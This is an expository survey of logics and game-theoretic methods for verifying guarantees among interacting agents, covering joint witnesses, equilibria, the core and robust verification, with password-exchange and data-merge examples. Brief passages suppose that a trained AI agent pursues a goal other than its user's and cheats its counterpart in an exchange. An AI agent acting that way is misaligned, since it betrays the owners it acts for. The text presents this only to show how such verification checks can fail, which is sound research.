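Sometimes agents can reach a joint witness by taking the same actions in a different order. Enqvist and Goranko illustrate this with an old river puzzle. Three sheep and three wolves want to cross a river in a boat that holds two animals, and one animal has to bring the boat back each time. Wherever wolves outnumber sheep, they eat the sheep. The six animals share the goal of eventually getting across, and the three sheep share the goal that no sheep ever gets eaten.

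Each guarantee holds separately. All six animals can cross if they cooperate, and the sheep can protect themselves by staying together on the first bank, where they can never face more than three wolves. But if all the animals decide at the same moment whether to board, no single set of strategies secures both guarantees. Enqvist and Goranko examine a plan in which a sheep and a wolf cross first. If the wolf stays behind, two sheep are left with three wolves. Enqvist and Goranko report that every other plan for getting everyone across has a similar problem.

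Now suppose that in each round the wolves choose first and the sheep respond. If the wolf does not board for the first crossing, the sheep can stay ashore too. Later in the plan, one sheep and one wolf are on the first bank, and the boat is on the far bank with the other four animals. If both wolves there board, the lone sheep would face three wolves after the crossing, but a sheep on the far bank can board as well, and the overloaded boat does not leave. With responses like these, the sheep can follow the plan safely, so a joint witness exists.

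Taking turns would not fix the send-or-keep exchange, because the agent that sends first has no protection until the other replies. A designer therefore has to check the actual protocol, including its timing.

### What the strategies must remember

In basic ATL, an agent that sees the whole state never needs to remember how it got there. Joint witnesses can require memory, even in very small models. Enqvist and Goranko's example has the structure of the following story. Agent 1 is at a hub, from which it can go to an archive or to an exit. The archive leads back to the hub, and the exit is final. Agents 1 and 2 together have the goal that agent 1 stays at the hub until it reaches the archive. Agent 1 by itself has the goal of eventually reaching the exit. (Agent 2 has no choices to make.)

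A strategy without memory makes the same choice every time agent 1 is at the hub, so the agent either always goes to the archive and never leaves, or exits without seeing the archive. It can achieve either goal alone, but to achieve both it must go to the archive the first time and to the exit the second. A language-model agent that receives only the current state in its prompt could not do this.

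Remembering the sequence of states may still not be enough. Enqvist and Goranko distinguish path-based strategies, which depend only on that sequence, from play-based strategies, which also depend on the actions each agent took. Most earlier logics of strategy use path-based strategies, but TLCGA uses play-based ones, and the earlier three-agent example shows why.

Suppose agent 1 stores records for two clients, agents 2 and 3. Agent 1 has room for both sets of records as long as both clients follow the plan. If either client departs from the plan in the first round, the system enters a "low space" state, and agent 1 must choose one set to keep. Coalition {1,2} has the goal that agent 2's records are always available, and {1,3} has the same goal for agent 3's records.

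| Who departs from the plan | Coalition still following it | What agent 1 must do |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | both | keep both sets of records |
| agent 3 | {1,2} | keep agent 2's records |
| agent 2 | {1,3} | keep agent 3's records |
| agents 2 and 3 | neither | keep either set |

If agent 1 knows who departed, it can follow the table, and the profile is a joint witness. If it knows only that the system went from "start" to "low space", it has to make the same choice in the second and third rows, so one of the two coalitions loses its guarantee. The agents in a real system would therefore need a log of who did what.

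A modeller can put the missing information into the states by replacing "low space" with several copies, one for each combination of actions that leads to it, though two copies are enough in this example. Path-based and play-based strategies then achieve the same things. Enqvist and Goranko show that the model grows at most quadratically, so a verifier can still use software written for path-based strategies.

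Without this step, any joint witness the software finds is still genuine, at least when the goals are about plain facts such as who has access, because every path-based strategy is also a play-based one. But the software may report that no joint witness exists when the agents could protect everyone by keeping a better log.

### Strategy Logic and the cost of checking

Strategy Logic is a more general language that has variables for strategies, much as algebra has variables for numbers. A formula can require a condition to hold for some strategy or for all strategies, and it can assign those strategies to agents. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and Perelli, 2011) developed a version for any number of agents acting at the same time, building on an earlier logic for two agents taking turns.

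Enqvist and Goranko translate goal assignments into this language. For the password exchange, let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be the strategies in the plan, and let *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub> stand for anything else the agents might do. The translation begins

∃*x*<sub>A</sub> ∃*x*<sub>B</sub> ∀*y*<sub>A</sub> ∀*y*<sub>B</sub>

and then requires all of the following:

| A's strategy | B's strategy | Goal |
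|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>A</sub> | *x*<sub>B</sub> | eventually (*a* ∧ *b*) |
| *x*<sub>A</sub> | *y*<sub>B</sub> | always (*b* → *a*) |
| *y*<sub>A</sub> | *x*<sub>B</sub> | always (*a* → *b*) |

The plan's strategies come first in the formula, so they cannot depend on which goal is being checked or which *y* the other agent uses, except through what the agents see during play. After the opening, the formula is just a list of goals joined by "and". Formulas of this shape belong to the conjunctive-goal fragment of Strategy Logic. The translation uses path-based strategies, so the verifier has to split the states first.

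The restriction to this fragment matters because full Strategy Logic is very hard to work with. Mogavero and colleagues showed that its model checking is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. *Reasoning about Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2017) reports that satisfiability is undecidable. The same researchers found that a one-goal fragment is no harder than ATL\*, but it allows only one temporal goal after each set of strategy choices, and the translated password formula has three.

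Enqvist and Goranko show that model checking for TLCGA takes time polynomial in the size of the model when the list of goals is fixed. The problem is then PTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. When the model is fixed, the time is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the exact complexity was unknown when the paper appeared. This bound stays manageable when the list of goals is short, as it is for the password exchange.

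| Language | What it can express | Checking a given model | Deciding whether any model exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | separate guarantees | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| TLCGA | joint witnesses | PTIME-complete in the model, within 2EXPTIME in the formula | within 3EXPTIME by the 2022 proof |
| One-goal Strategy Logic | one goal per set of strategy choices | 2EXPTIME-complete | within 2EXPTIME |
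| Full Strategy Logic | any combination of goals and strategy choices | non-elementary | undecidable |

A designer can use the last column to find out whether any protocol could meet the owners' request. For goals about the next state, Enqvist and Goranko extend the kind of test described earlier for separate guarantees. Suppose two goal assignments must both hold, each with its own joint witness. The agents can split into disjoint groups, and each group can follow its part of either witness. A group then secures every goal that its chosen assignment gives to coalitions inside the group. If some split secures goals that contradict each other, no protocol satisfies both assignments. The test also covers denials. For a fixed number of agents, there are only polynomially many splits to try.

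For goals over time, the 2022 paper gives two different upper bounds on the time needed to decide satisfiability. Its introduction at one point gives doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME), but the proof supports only triply exponential time (3EXPTIME). The proof translates TLCGA into a language for repeated calculations like the one with the growing set of states. Satisfiability in that language can be decided in doubly exponential time, but the translation can make a formula exponentially longer, which adds the third exponential. In slides from 2024, Goranko gave a better bound, exponential memory, and conjectured that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which would make it no harder than for ATL.

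These worst-case results do not provide a usable tool. In 2022, Enqvist and Goranko still listed practically efficient algorithms for model checking and satisfiability as future work.

### Co-equilibrium

A joint witness can protect any coalitions the designer lists. Enqvist and Goranko call the profile a co-equilibrium when the list contains each individual agent and the group of all agents. A co-equilibrium achieves the shared goal if everyone follows it, and it secures each agent's own goal as long as that agent follows it, even if all the others deviate. The deposit plan is a co-equilibrium of the password exchange.

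This definition must include the shared goal. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* gives a shorter formula that lists only the individual goals. Under that formula, two agents that keep their passwords forever would be in co-equilibrium because neither is ever exposed, even though their owners would never get their exchange.

Enqvist and Goranko point out that a co-equilibrium is close to the "*t*-immune" profiles from distributed computing, which Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced in 2006. In a *t*-immune profile, no group of up to *t* agents can harm the others by departing from the plan. With *n* agents, a co-equilibrium essentially corresponds to *t* = *n* − 1, where an agent who follows the plan is safe even if all the others depart from it.

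A check for co-equilibrium can miss groups of intermediate size. In the storage example, it covers only single agents and all three together, but the promise about agent 2's records belongs to the pair {1,2}. An owner whose protection depends on two agents working together should therefore list that pair explicitly.

Many systems have no co-equilibrium, as the send-or-keep exchange shows. Enqvist and Goranko call a co-equilibrium the ideal case and also consider weaker kinds of stability, in which some agents miss their goals but cannot achieve them by departing from the plan. An ordinary equilibrium is one of these, though they doubt its value when agents can only win or lose, since a losing agent risks nothing by departing. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) studies another, the core, which excludes a profile if some group of losing agents has a joint strategy that guarantees all their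 goals. A profile in the core can still leave an agent without its goal, even if the agent belongs to a coalition that could have guaranteed the goals of all its members.

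## Guarantees that rely on agents pursuing their preferences

In the send-or-keep exchange, the other agent can cheat whichever agent sends first, so no plan that completes the exchange can protect both owners against all behaviour. But B might not want to cheat. If A's owner knows what B wants, it can accept a weaker guarantee that holds as long as B pursues its own preferences. Researchers call checking such guarantees rational verification.

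In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025), Brice explains the appeal of such guarantees by comparing a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing button 1, so its designers have good reason to check it against all behaviour. The car should reach its destination without killing anyone, but if all other drivers conspired to kill the passenger, the best plan would be to keep the car locked in a garage. A check against all behaviour would therefore reject any car that leaves the garage, including one that is safe among drivers who want to get home.

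*Cooperative Concurrent Games* applies the same reasoning to AI assistants that deal with one another on behalf of their users. It assumes each agent's preference is the goal its user delegated, written as a temporal formula. A trained agent may pursue a different goal, in which case the verifier has checked a model that doesn't match the agent in use.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Rational behaviour usually means that the agents play an equilibrium. A verifier can then ask two questions about a property:

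- Is it true in some equilibrium? (The literature calls this problem E-Nash.)
- Is it true in every equilibrium? (This is A-Nash.)

A designer who can tell the agents which strategy profile to follow may only need the property to hold in at least one equilibrium (E-Nash), since no agent gains by deviating from an equilibrium on its own. An owner who has no say in which equilibrium the agents reach needs the property to hold in all of them (A-Nash). One algorithm can answer both questions, because a property holds in every equilibrium exactly when its negation holds in none.

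Suppose A and B are in the one-round password exchange, and each wants a fair swap above all and otherwise its own side's advantage.

| A sends | B sends | Result | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true password | true password | both have access | 3 | 3 |
| true password | false password | only B has access | 0 | 2 |
| false password | true password | only A has access | 2 | 0 |
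| false password | false password | neither has access | 1 | 1 |

In every equilibrium, either both agents have access or neither does. Neither agent can guarantee this alone, because whichever password it sends, the other agent might send a different kind. When both passwords are true, an agent that switches lowers its payoff from 3 to 2, and when both are false, from 1 to 0, so both outcomes are equilibria. In the two middle rows, the agent that sent the true password can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching, so neither row is an equilibrium.

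The agents complete the exchange in at least one equilibrium but not in every one, because agents that expect each other to cheat will both send false passwords.

These answers assume deterministic strategies. If the agents can choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, in which each sends its true password with probability one half. Each agent then expects a payoff of 1.5 whichever password it sends, so neither gains by switching. One-sided access occurs half the time in this equilibrium. A verifier therefore has to decide which strategies to allow before relying on a claim about every equilibrium.

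The owners can get a stronger result by agreeing on a penalty. Suppose an agent loses 2 points for sending a false password. Each agent now does better by sending its true password, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if the other sends a true password, and 0 instead of −1 if the other sends a false one. Both agents sending true passwords is the only equilibrium, even with random strategies, so the exchange succeeds in every equilibrium. Success is still not guaranteed for all possible behaviour, since either agent could send a false password and accept the penalty.

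In longer games, where agents have temporal goals, both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, even for two agents with opposite goals. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* lists a few programs that can check such games, including EVE and PRISM-games. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), nobody seems to have used model checking with strategic logics to test whether negotiating language-model agents keep to their protocol. The paper's software checks individual messages against fixed rules while the agents run, which is practical for live use but proves nothing about the full range of the agents' possible behavior.

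### When there is no equilibrium

If a game has no equilibria, every property is trivially "true in every equilibrium". In matching pennies, one agent wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. With deterministic strategies, one of them always gains by switching, so there is no equilibrium. If a match counts as a breach, it is then true both that every equilibrium is free of breaches and that every equilibrium contains one. A verifier should therefore check that an equilibrium exists before relying on the result.

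Brice studies this problem for a check in which one agent, A, has a fixed strategy. The verifier tests whether A gets more than a stated payoff in every equilibrium among the other agents. It builds A's strategy into the game, so that A has no choices left, and then searches for an equilibrium in which A gets that payoff or less.

Brice also considers subgame-perfect equilibria, which must remain equilibria after every possible history of play. Suppose B threatens to stop all future exchanges after a single bad password, although stopping would hurt B as well. An ordinary equilibrium can depend on that threat because A never triggers it, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires that B would want to carry it out if A did.

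When payoffs are long-run averages, ordinary equilibria always exist but subgame-perfect ones may not. In one of Brice's examples, the fixed agent receives 0 on every play but still passes a check for a payoff above 1, because no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists among the other agents. A strategy can therefore pass the check by leaving the other agents without a rational response, which Brice calls the "temptation of chaos".

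Brice repairs this by requiring responses that are as rational as possible. The verifier finds the smallest margin ε for which there is a profile where no agent can gain more than ε by switching, after any history. It then checks every profile that meets this margin. In the example, the smallest ε is 1, and the fixed agent now passes only for thresholds below 0, as it should. The repaired problem can be solved in polynomial time given a solver for NP problems, so it is only moderately harder than the original, which is coNP-complete.

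The check is harder for other kinds of payoff. Brice proves that it is undecidable in energy games, where each agent must keep a running balance at or above zero. If later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, the check is at least as hard as a problem whose decidability has long been open.

### Agents with nothing to lose

Enqvist and Goranko's doubt about win-or-lose games remains even when equilibria exist. In these games, a profile is an equilibrium as long as no losing agent can win by changing only its own strategy, but nothing deters a losing agent from changing it anyway.

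A guarantee that holds in every equilibrium can still fail if an agent is indifferent between its actions. Suppose agents A and C each choose one of two radio channels at the same time. A wins if the channels match, and C loses whatever happens. The channels match in every equilibrium, because A would switch if they didn't. "A wins" is therefore true in every equilibrium. But C is no worse off if it changes channel, and then A loses.

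Enqvist and Goranko accept that equilibrium makes good sense when agents achieve their goals to some degree, because an agent that deviates can then end up worse off. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the probability that an agent's goal comes true as its payoff, so an agent with a 30% chance of success can lose by deviating. The paper also measures how far a profile is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the largest gain that any one agent could make by switching strategy. If exploitability is 0.02, no agent can raise its chance of success by more than two percentage points.

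Even in an equilibrium, an agent can have a low probability of achieving its goal. Adalat and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium that also meets a required probability for one chosen agent. The other agents' requirements may fail in that equilibrium, so a result for the chosen agent does not extend to the whole group.

With graded payoffs, the other agents can also plan to punish a deviation by lowering the deviator's payoff. This works only if that payoff can still be lowered. If C's chance of success is zero on both channels, neither grading nor punishment gives it a reason to stay.

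Another reply is to require the profile to be a strong secure equilibrium, a concept Brice examines. In such an equilibrium, no coalition can harm another agent without also harming one of its own members. The matching channels fail this condition because C can harm A without harming itself. Brice argues that the condition suits protocols among agents that do not trust one another. Deciding whether a suitable profile exists is PSPACE-complete when the goals are parity conditions, a standard form.

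### What coalitions would agree to leave

An equilibrium accounts only for agents that change strategy alone, but agents may also be able to form binding agreements. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* handles such agreements with the core, which excludes a strategy profile if some coalition of losing agents has a beneficial deviation, meaning a joint strategy that guarantees a win for every member.

An equilibrium can lie outside the core. Suppose agents A and B each win if and only if both deposit their passwords with the intermediary. If neither deposits, neither can win by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is outside the core because the two agents can guarantee that they both win by depositing together.

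The core can also include a profile that is not an equilibrium. In the channel game, profiles with mismatched channels are in the core, because A alone cannot guarantee a match and C cannot win at all. "A wins" is therefore false in some core profiles, so a verifier who checked the core would not falsely reassure A's owner, as one who checked the equilibria would.

In these win-or-lose games the core is never empty. To show this, we start with any profile. If some losing agents can guarantee all their goals, they switch to the strategies that do so, and then they win whatever anyone else does. We repeat this with the agents that are still losing. Each round adds at least one permanent winner, so the process must stop, and it stops at a profile in the core. Owners also get a modest guarantee, because if a coalition can force all its members' goals, at least one of its members wins in every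 core profile.

ATL\* can express whether some core profile has a property φ. The verifier looks for a set *W* of winners that satisfies both of these conditions, where *N* is the set of all agents:

- ⟨⟨*N*⟩⟩ (φ ∧ every agent in *W* achieves its goal ∧ no other agent does)
- ¬⟨⟨*L*⟩⟩ (every agent in *L* achieves its goal), for each non-empty coalition *L* of agents outside *W*

Neither condition refers to the strategies in the profile. Whether *L* can force its goals depends only on the game, so the verifier needs only to identify the losing agents. To check that φ holds in every core profile, it tests whether any core profile satisfies ¬φ. A model checker for ATL\*, such as MCMAS, can therefore run this test.

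This definition assumes that outsiders might do anything to stop a deviation. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* questions this assumption with a two-agent game in which each agent chooses *a* or *b*. If both choose *a*, agent 1 wins. If agent 1 chooses *a* and agent 2 chooses *b*, agent 2 wins. If agent 1 chooses *b*, nobody wins. The profile in which both choose *a* is in the core, because if agent 2 switched to *b*, agent 1 could switch too and nobody would win. The paper treats that threat as not credible and defines a strong core, in which outsiders may block a deviation only if everyone who was winning before still wins. Agent 1 would no longer win if it switched to *b*, so it may not block agent 2's deviation, and the profile is not in the strong core.

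The objection from the channel game applies here too. Once agent 2 has switched, agent 1 loses no matter what it chooses, so carrying out the threat leaves it no worse off. The strong core rules out spite, so an owner relying on it would need evidence that the agents are not spiteful. The paper does not claim that the strong core is always the right choice.

| Question, for two or more agents | Core | Strong core |
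|---|---|---|
| Is a given joint strategy a beneficial deviation from a given profile? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a given profile in the core? | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does some core profile, or every one, have a given property? | 2EXPTIME-complete | within 3EXPTIME |
| Can it be empty? | no | yes, with four or more agents |

The problem in the top row is the easiest because the verifier already has the deviation and can build it into the model, so it only has to search over the outsiders' behaviour. The strong core has a higher bound because its definition seems to need Strategy Logic, where the verifier must consider a deviation and then a response to it. An automated search found the four-agent game with an empty strong core, and according to the paper, such a game would be hard to find by hand.

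### Long-run average payoffs

Win-or-lose objectives don't capture how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. In a mean-payoff game, each state assigns every agent a number, and an agent's payoff is the long-run average of its numbers. A coalition has a beneficial deviation if it can guarantee every member a higher average than the current strategy profile gives, whatever the other agents do.

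Cooperation can raise everyone's payoff. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*, describe two agents that each earn rewards at a different place and can reach either place only by choosing the same direction. If agent 1 always chooses left and agent 2 always chooses right, they stay where they are. This is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0 each, but it is outside the core because they can agree to visit the two places in turn and earn an average of ¼ each. Taking turns requires a strategy with memory, since the agents have to remember which place they visited last.

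With three agents, though, the core can be empty. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* gives an example in which the agents settle on one of three permanent results, and any pair that prefers a different one can force it at the start.

| Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who would deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3, to blue |
| blue | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 3, to yellow |
| yellow | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2, to red |
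| no agreement | −1 | −1 | −1 | all three, to any result |

If the core is empty, every profile has a coalition that would prefer to deviate, so any statement about "every core profile" is vacuously true and guarantees nothing. Gutierrez and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for the core to be non-empty when agents have finite memory. They represent the payoffs that a coalition can guarantee as regions in space, and use this to prove tight complexity bounds for checking temporal properties of the core.

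The ATL\* test for the core does not work for games with average payoffs. In a win-or-lose game, a losing coalition's target is always to win. With average payoffs, the target depends on the current profile's payoffs, and the ATL\* formula cannot refer to that profile. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) extends ATL\* to express that a coalition has a single strategy that secures both a temporal goal and a minimum average payoff. The extended logic can express a deviation from fixed payoffs, such as those in the "red" row, but it cannot compare a deviation's payoffs with those of the current profile.

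That logic lets an owner specify a level of performance without assuming anything about the other agents' preferences. In Najib's example, two warehouse robots must cooperate to serve two loading bays while other traffic blocks the aisle. By alternating between the bays, they can guarantee each production line an average service level of ⅓, which is the highest level possible for every line at once. When the specification sets a minimum on one average, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL\*.

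### Logics with preferences built in

Equilibria and the core are defined for games whose preferences are already specified. Some recent logics include preferences in the model and let formulas refer directly to rational choice. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) gives each agent a ranking of the possible plays from each state. One strategy dominates another if it gives the agent a better play whatever the others do. A coalition has a rational ability if it can secure its goal with strategies that no other strategy dominates.

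The restriction applies only to the coalition whose ability is being checked, and the other agents may still do anything. In the exchange with a fine, A can protect its owner's data by sending a false password. But sending the true password dominates sending a false one, so A has the ability to protect the data but not the rational ability. An owner who checked only the ordinary ATL guarantee would be relying on A to send a false password when A has a reason not to.

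Avoiding dominated strategies is a weak requirement, because an agent can meet it without predicting what anyone else will do. In an example from Li and colleagues, two vehicles meet at a crossing. Driving on is not dominated, since the other vehicle might wait, so two rational vehicles can both drive on and crash. In return, the logic is easier to compute with. If preferences stay stable over time, its formulas translate efficiently into ATL, so deciding whether a list of guarantees is satisfiable is no harder than it is for ATL. Li and colleagues also provide an algorithm for checking a given model, but it covers only a restricted class of preferences that they call short-sighted.

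*Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (Guelev, 2020) earlier added an operator for stating that an agent prefers plays with one temporal property to plays with another. A modeller can use it to give an agent several ranked objectives. The language also covers coalitions that form and break up during play. Adding the operator leaves the logic decidable. In both approaches, the modeller supplies the preferences and uses the logic to derive what follows from them.

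### One wrong payoff

If the supplied preferences are wrong, a correct calculation can give a false guarantee. In the exchange with a fine, the verifier assumed that B values sole access at 2. Suppose training actually led B to value it at 6. Every other value stays the same, and the fine still takes 2 points from anyone who sends a false password.

| A sends | B sends | A's payoff | B's payoff as assumed | B's actual payoff |
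|---|---|---|---|---|
| true password | true password | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| true password | false password | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| false password | true password | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false password | false password | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the assumed payoffs, the only equilibrium is the top row, where the exchange succeeds. One of those payoffs is wrong, and with the actual value B gains by cheating an honest A, so the top row is no longer an equilibrium. A still does better by sending its true password whatever B does, so the only equilibrium is the second row, where B has access and A does not.

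Telling A about B's real preferences would not help. A would know that B was going to cheat, but sending a false password would bring a fine and a payoff of −1, which is worse than 0. The owners would have to change the rules.

The verifier can calculate how large an error the guarantee tolerates. If B values sole access at less than 5, a successful exchange is the only equilibrium. At exactly 5, B is indifferent between honesty and cheating, so the exchange succeeds in some equilibria and fails in others. Above 5, the breach is the only equilibrium. Each point added to the fine raises this limit of 5 by one point, provided that B minds paying the fine. If B gives the fine no weight, the limit falls to 3, however large the fine is.

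## Guarantees that hold for every preference the data allow

A verifier can check a guarantee without knowing exactly what B wants. In the exchange with a fine, success is the only equilibrium whenever B values sole access at less than 5. If the evidence places B's value between 2 and 4, the guarantee holds throughout that range. A range of 2 to 6 includes values that lead to a breach, so the guarantee fails the check even if the best single estimate is 3.

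Researchers call a guarantee robust if it holds for every member of a set of possible preferences or models. A robust guarantee over preferences relies on B pursuing its own preferences, but not on the verifier having identified them correctly.

More data can improve a single estimate without making it safe to rely on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) shows that when each agent's reward is learned from *N* comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. When the error is small, an agent can gain only a little by departing from the equilibrium that the verifier computed, but that can be enough to make it depart. If the verifier estimates B's value at 4.9 and the true value is 5.1, B gains only 0.1 by cheating an honest A, but A's owner still loses its data.

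Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, describe a similar weakness in language models trained on human judgments, which they call "fragile consensus". A model may learn to favour answers whose lead in the preference data is too slim to distinguish from noise, so that a small change in the data would reverse the ranking. Their method surrounds the estimated preferences with a set of plausible alternatives and looks for one policy, or rule for choosing answers, that does best in the worst case:

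max over policies π, min over competitors ν and preferences *p* in the set, of the rate at which π beats ν under *p*.

The full version also penalises policies that stray far from a reference model. The exact problem belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem whose value never exceeds the true worst case by more than a small error that the user controls, so the approximation is conservative. In a summarisation test, language-model judges preferred the robust policy to the standard one in five of six configurations. The method trains a single model on people's preferences, so it does not cover groups of agents with their own preferences.

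### One plan for each preference, or one plan for all

Write Θ for the feasible preference set. A robust guarantee could mean either of two things:

- ∀θ ∈ Θ ∃σ: for every preference there is a profile that secures the goal.
- ∃σ ∀θ ∈ Θ: there is one profile that secures the goal for every preference.

The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa. The following example does not come from the literature. Agents A and B must merge their companies' datasets in format *x* or format *y*. They choose simultaneously, and the merge works only if they choose the same format. A accepts either format. B wants a particular one, but the preference data do not show which. The goal is a merged dataset in the format B wants.

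| A chooses | B chooses | Result | Goal met if B wants *x*? | Goal met if B wants *y*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x* | merged in *x* | yes | no |
| *y* | *y* | merged in *y* | no | yes |
| *x* | *y* | no merge | no | no |
| *y* | *x* | no merge | no | no |

The first statement is true, because both agents can choose *x* if B wants *x*, and *y* if B wants *y*. The second is false, because no row has "yes" in both of the last two columns. B presumably knows which format it wants and can choose it, but this does not help, because A still has to choose without knowing. If A tosses a coin, B gets the format it wants half the time.

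An opening round in which B announces a format solves the problem. Both agents then use that format, so the same plan works for both preferences. A verifier can approve the protocol without learning which format B wants, because A learns it in time.

The plan depends on B telling the truth. Suppose B values its preferred format at 1 point and the other at nothing, and the protocol gives B a 2-point bonus for announcing *y* because *y* takes more work. If B wants *x*, it gets 1 point by saying so and 2 by announcing *y*, so it lies and the dataset ends up in the wrong format. A bonus of less than 1 point would keep B honest. If the verifier knows only that B values its preferred format at between 0.5 and 3 points, the bonus has to be less than 0.5 points to guarantee that B is honest.

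### Two kinds of robust equilibrium

When agents act on their preferences, the verifier also has to decide what counts as an equilibrium while the payoffs are uncertain. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, studied games whose payoffs lie somewhere in a given set, with no probabilities attached. They compared two definitions:

- In an ex post equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching, whichever payoffs in the set are the true ones.
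- In a robust-optimization equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one for its own worst case, given what the others do.

Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium. A finite game with a bounded set of payoffs always has a robust-optimization equilibrium but may have no ex post equilibrium.

In an example from *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026), an agent has two actions, which reach its target with probabilities *p* and *q*. Here *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and *q* is between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the second action, because its lowest possible probability of success is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the first. But if *p* is 0.8, the first action would have been better. No choice is best for all possible values, so there is no ex post equilibrium.

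The ex post definition suits cases where B knows its own preferences but the verifier does not, since B then has no reason to guard against having some other preference. The worst-case definition suits agents that are unsure of their own payoffs. He and Parker use the name "robust Nash equilibrium" for the ex post definition, while McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, use it for the worst-case definition.

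McMahan and colleagues allow the rewards themselves to be uncertain, which brings their work closer to uncertain preferences. They show that finding a worst-case equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium in an arbitrary game, even when two agents with opposite interests each choose only once. This is because the worst case can depend on both agents' strategies together, and the game then no longer behaves like one with opposite interests. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the effect of the uncertainty splits into a separate part for each agent. This condition holds for two common kinds of uncertainty set, those that limit the error in each payoff and those that limit the total error.

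### Checking games with uncertain probabilities

The most complete tools handle uncertainty about how a system behaves rather than about what its agents want. In a concurrent stochastic game, each combination of actions gives a probability for every possible next state. The robust version by He and Parker replaces each list of probabilities with a set of possible lists. Their software handles the interval version, in which every probability has a lower and an upper bound. Nature, again treated as an agent, chooses values within the bounds.

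When two agents have opposite goals, nature sides with the opponent of the agent that wants the guarantee. The program gives every state a provisional value and then repeats these steps:

1. For each combination of actions, find the worst probabilities within the bounds by making the worst next states as likely as possible.
2. Use these probabilities to fill in a payoff table for the present choice.
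3. Solve the table as a one-round game and take the result as the state's new value.

The program stops when the values settle. He and Parker prove that the agent can guarantee the same value whether nature commits to its probabilities before or after the agents choose their strategies.

When the two agents have separate goals, the program searches for a profile that is an equilibrium, up to a small margin, under all the possible probabilities. It first finds candidates by assuming that nature chooses the probabilities to reduce the agents' total payoff. For each candidate, it then calculates the most that either agent could gain by deviating under any probabilities within the bounds. It discards the candidate if this gain exceeds the margin, which sometimes leaves no candidates.

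He and Parker added both methods to PRISM-games and timed them on a laptop-class processor. These are some of their results, in seconds:

| Benchmark | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot coordination, opposite goals | 20,450 | 16 | 32 |
| Aloha network protocol, opposite goals | 413,035 | 226 | 292 |
| Robot coordination, separate goals | 20,450 | 9 | 2,896 |
| Aloha network protocol, separate goals | 413,035 | 4 | 3,306 |
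| Medium access, separate goals | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 |

When the agents had opposite goals, adding intervals at most doubled the running time, and the program handled models with more than two million states. When they had separate goals, one check took over 800 times as long. Each round of that calculation can take exponential time in the worst case, because the program must list all the equilibria of the payoff table.

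### Uncertainties that move together

The result by He and Parker about the order of choice assumes that nature chooses separately for each state and each combination of actions. Preferences don't fit this assumption, because B wants the same format throughout the merge. If nature could decide separately whether B likes each result, it could make B dislike both formats, and the verifier would reject the merge protocol even with the opening announcement. Treating linked uncertainties as separate is safe, but it can rule out plans that work.

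Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, allow probabilities to depend on shared parameters. In their example, two companies use a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If only one treats its water, quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + *x*, and stays high with probability 0.75 − *x*. The parameter *x* is somewhere between 0 and 0.25. A company that treats its water therefore has at least this chance of high quality after two steps:

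(0.5 + *x*)(0.75 − *x*) ≥ 0.375.

If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, both could be 0.5, and the guaranteed chance would fall to 0.25.

Berthon and colleagues check guarantees written in a probabilistic version of ATL, such as "coalition *C* can reach the goal with probability at least 0.8". The agents may see only part of the state, and their memory has a fixed number of settings because the problem is undecidable with unlimited memory. This memory can do more than a record of the last few observations. For example, two settings are enough for an agent to remember indefinitely whether B announced *x* or *y*, but an agent that recalls only its last ten observations would lose the announcement after ten more.

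| What is uncertain | Upper bound on the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Each probability may be off by up to ε | within NP, given a solver for NP problems |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | within NP, given a solver for NP problems |
| Any number of shared parameters | deciding statements about real numbers with three alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every" |

The first two bounds are for coalitions that do not randomise. Berthon and colleagues provide no software or benchmark times.

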